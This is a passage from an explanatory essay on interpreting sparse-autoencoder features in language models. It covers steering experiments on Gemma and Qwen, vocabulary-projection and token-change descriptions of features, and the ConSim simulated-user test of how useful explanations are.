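The result is clearer in Gemma. A feature with a similar label, pushed to −200, lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1%. It also raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%, and 88.9% of the answers were still intact. Since every answer used the "we" voice and 61.1% kept their disclaimer, most answers had both. I would call the label incomplete rather than wrong, because it doesn't mention the "we" voice.

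We don't know how often this happens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features with a rule fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, which they rejected on inspection, and missed the disclaimer feature. The screen couldn't have found much, because Qwen's text is already breaking down at the strengths that change its style. They also took the labels from their own prompts, and a broad corpus might have given better ones.

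Pushing against three Qwen features together at −500 made the model fill recipes and instructions with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that distorted the vectors equally produced such codes in only 6 of 2,400, but random directions have mild effects in general. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed against five other sets of three features, none produced the codes, yet between 8.3% and 54.2% of the answers broke down in other ways, compared with 4.2% for the original set. A researcher who counts any damage as an effect will therefore find that nearly every feature has a larger effect than a random direction. The comparison should include other features of equal size, and the test should measure the specific effect that the label predicts.

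### Describing a feature by what it promotes

If labels from activating text say little about effects, we can also label the effects directly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do this in two ways. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction $v_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its last vector into one score per token:

$$w=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. To finish VocabProj, a language model writes a description from the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest values in $w$. The second method, TokenChange, raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. VocabProj needs only one multiplication but, unlike TokenChange, ignores the layers between the feature and the model's output.

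To test a description, Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated text while raising the feature, and again while raising each of two random features. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Across thousands of features from four models, output-based descriptions did better on this steering test, sometimes by 15 to 30 points, although descriptions from activating text better predicted when a feature fires. TokenChange has an advantage on the steering test because it uses the same intervention. VocabProj doesn't use that intervention, and it also beat the descriptions from activating text. Combining both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

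They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the two descriptions complemented each other, or the output description was a more general version of the input one.

Output descriptions can also cover features that clustering can't label because no recorded text activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never fired on the texts in Neuronpedia's records and built prompts from the tokens each feature promotes. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the MLP layers.

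For the invented "back" feature, the promoted tokens might include "guarantee", "pain" and "pack". All three often follow "back", though they share no single topic. Arad and colleagues found real features like this, including one for "contact" that made the model write "lenses". The method helps less with features whose effect no word expresses, such as a feature for position in a sentence.

### Whether a reader can use the explanation

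A label with a proven effect may still not help anyone. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measures an explanation's usefulness by whether it lets someone predict a classifier's answers. A language model takes the role of the user. It receives the task, the important concepts for each class and, in some versions, example texts with the classifier's answers. It then predicts the classifier's answers on new texts, which come without explanations because those would give the answers away. The score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

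The experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the user and ran 24,560 settings, covering biographies sorted by occupation, two sets of film reviews and tweets sorted by emotion. It compared five ways of extracting concepts from the classifier's vectors. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds each vector by only adding parts, ranked first and beat no explanation in 65% of comparisons. Sparse autoencoders did so in 57%. PCA and SVD, which compress the vectors into as few dimensions as possible, ranked below giving no explanation.

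They also compared naming a concept by the words that activate it most with naming it by the best match from labels that OpenAI's o1 model had suggested in advance. The words worked better, and on one set of film reviews the labels ranked below giving no explanation at all. The o1 model wrote its labels without reading any concept's texts, so this doesn't directly test cluster names, but it is still a reason to show readers a few characteristic words next to a fluent label.

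The explanations made no measurable difference when the simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, was given the class names. It apparently identified surgeons' biographies without relying on the explanations. The explanations clearly helped only when Poché and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders such as "Class_0". People also know what a surgeon is, so the explanations may help less in ordinary use than in the test with placeholders.

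Two Gemini models ranked the methods similarly, but this is only agreement between language models. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof people would rank the methods the same way. A language model processes a 2,000-token prompt without getting tired or skipping lines. It may also find links between a list of words and a class that a person would miss, or miss links that a person would find obvious. A small study with people, limited to the best few methods, would be a sensible check.

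Simulation also can't replace intervention. The director's name would help a reader predict the film classifier's answers even if the classifier never used the name, but the prediction would fail on a bad review of that director's work.
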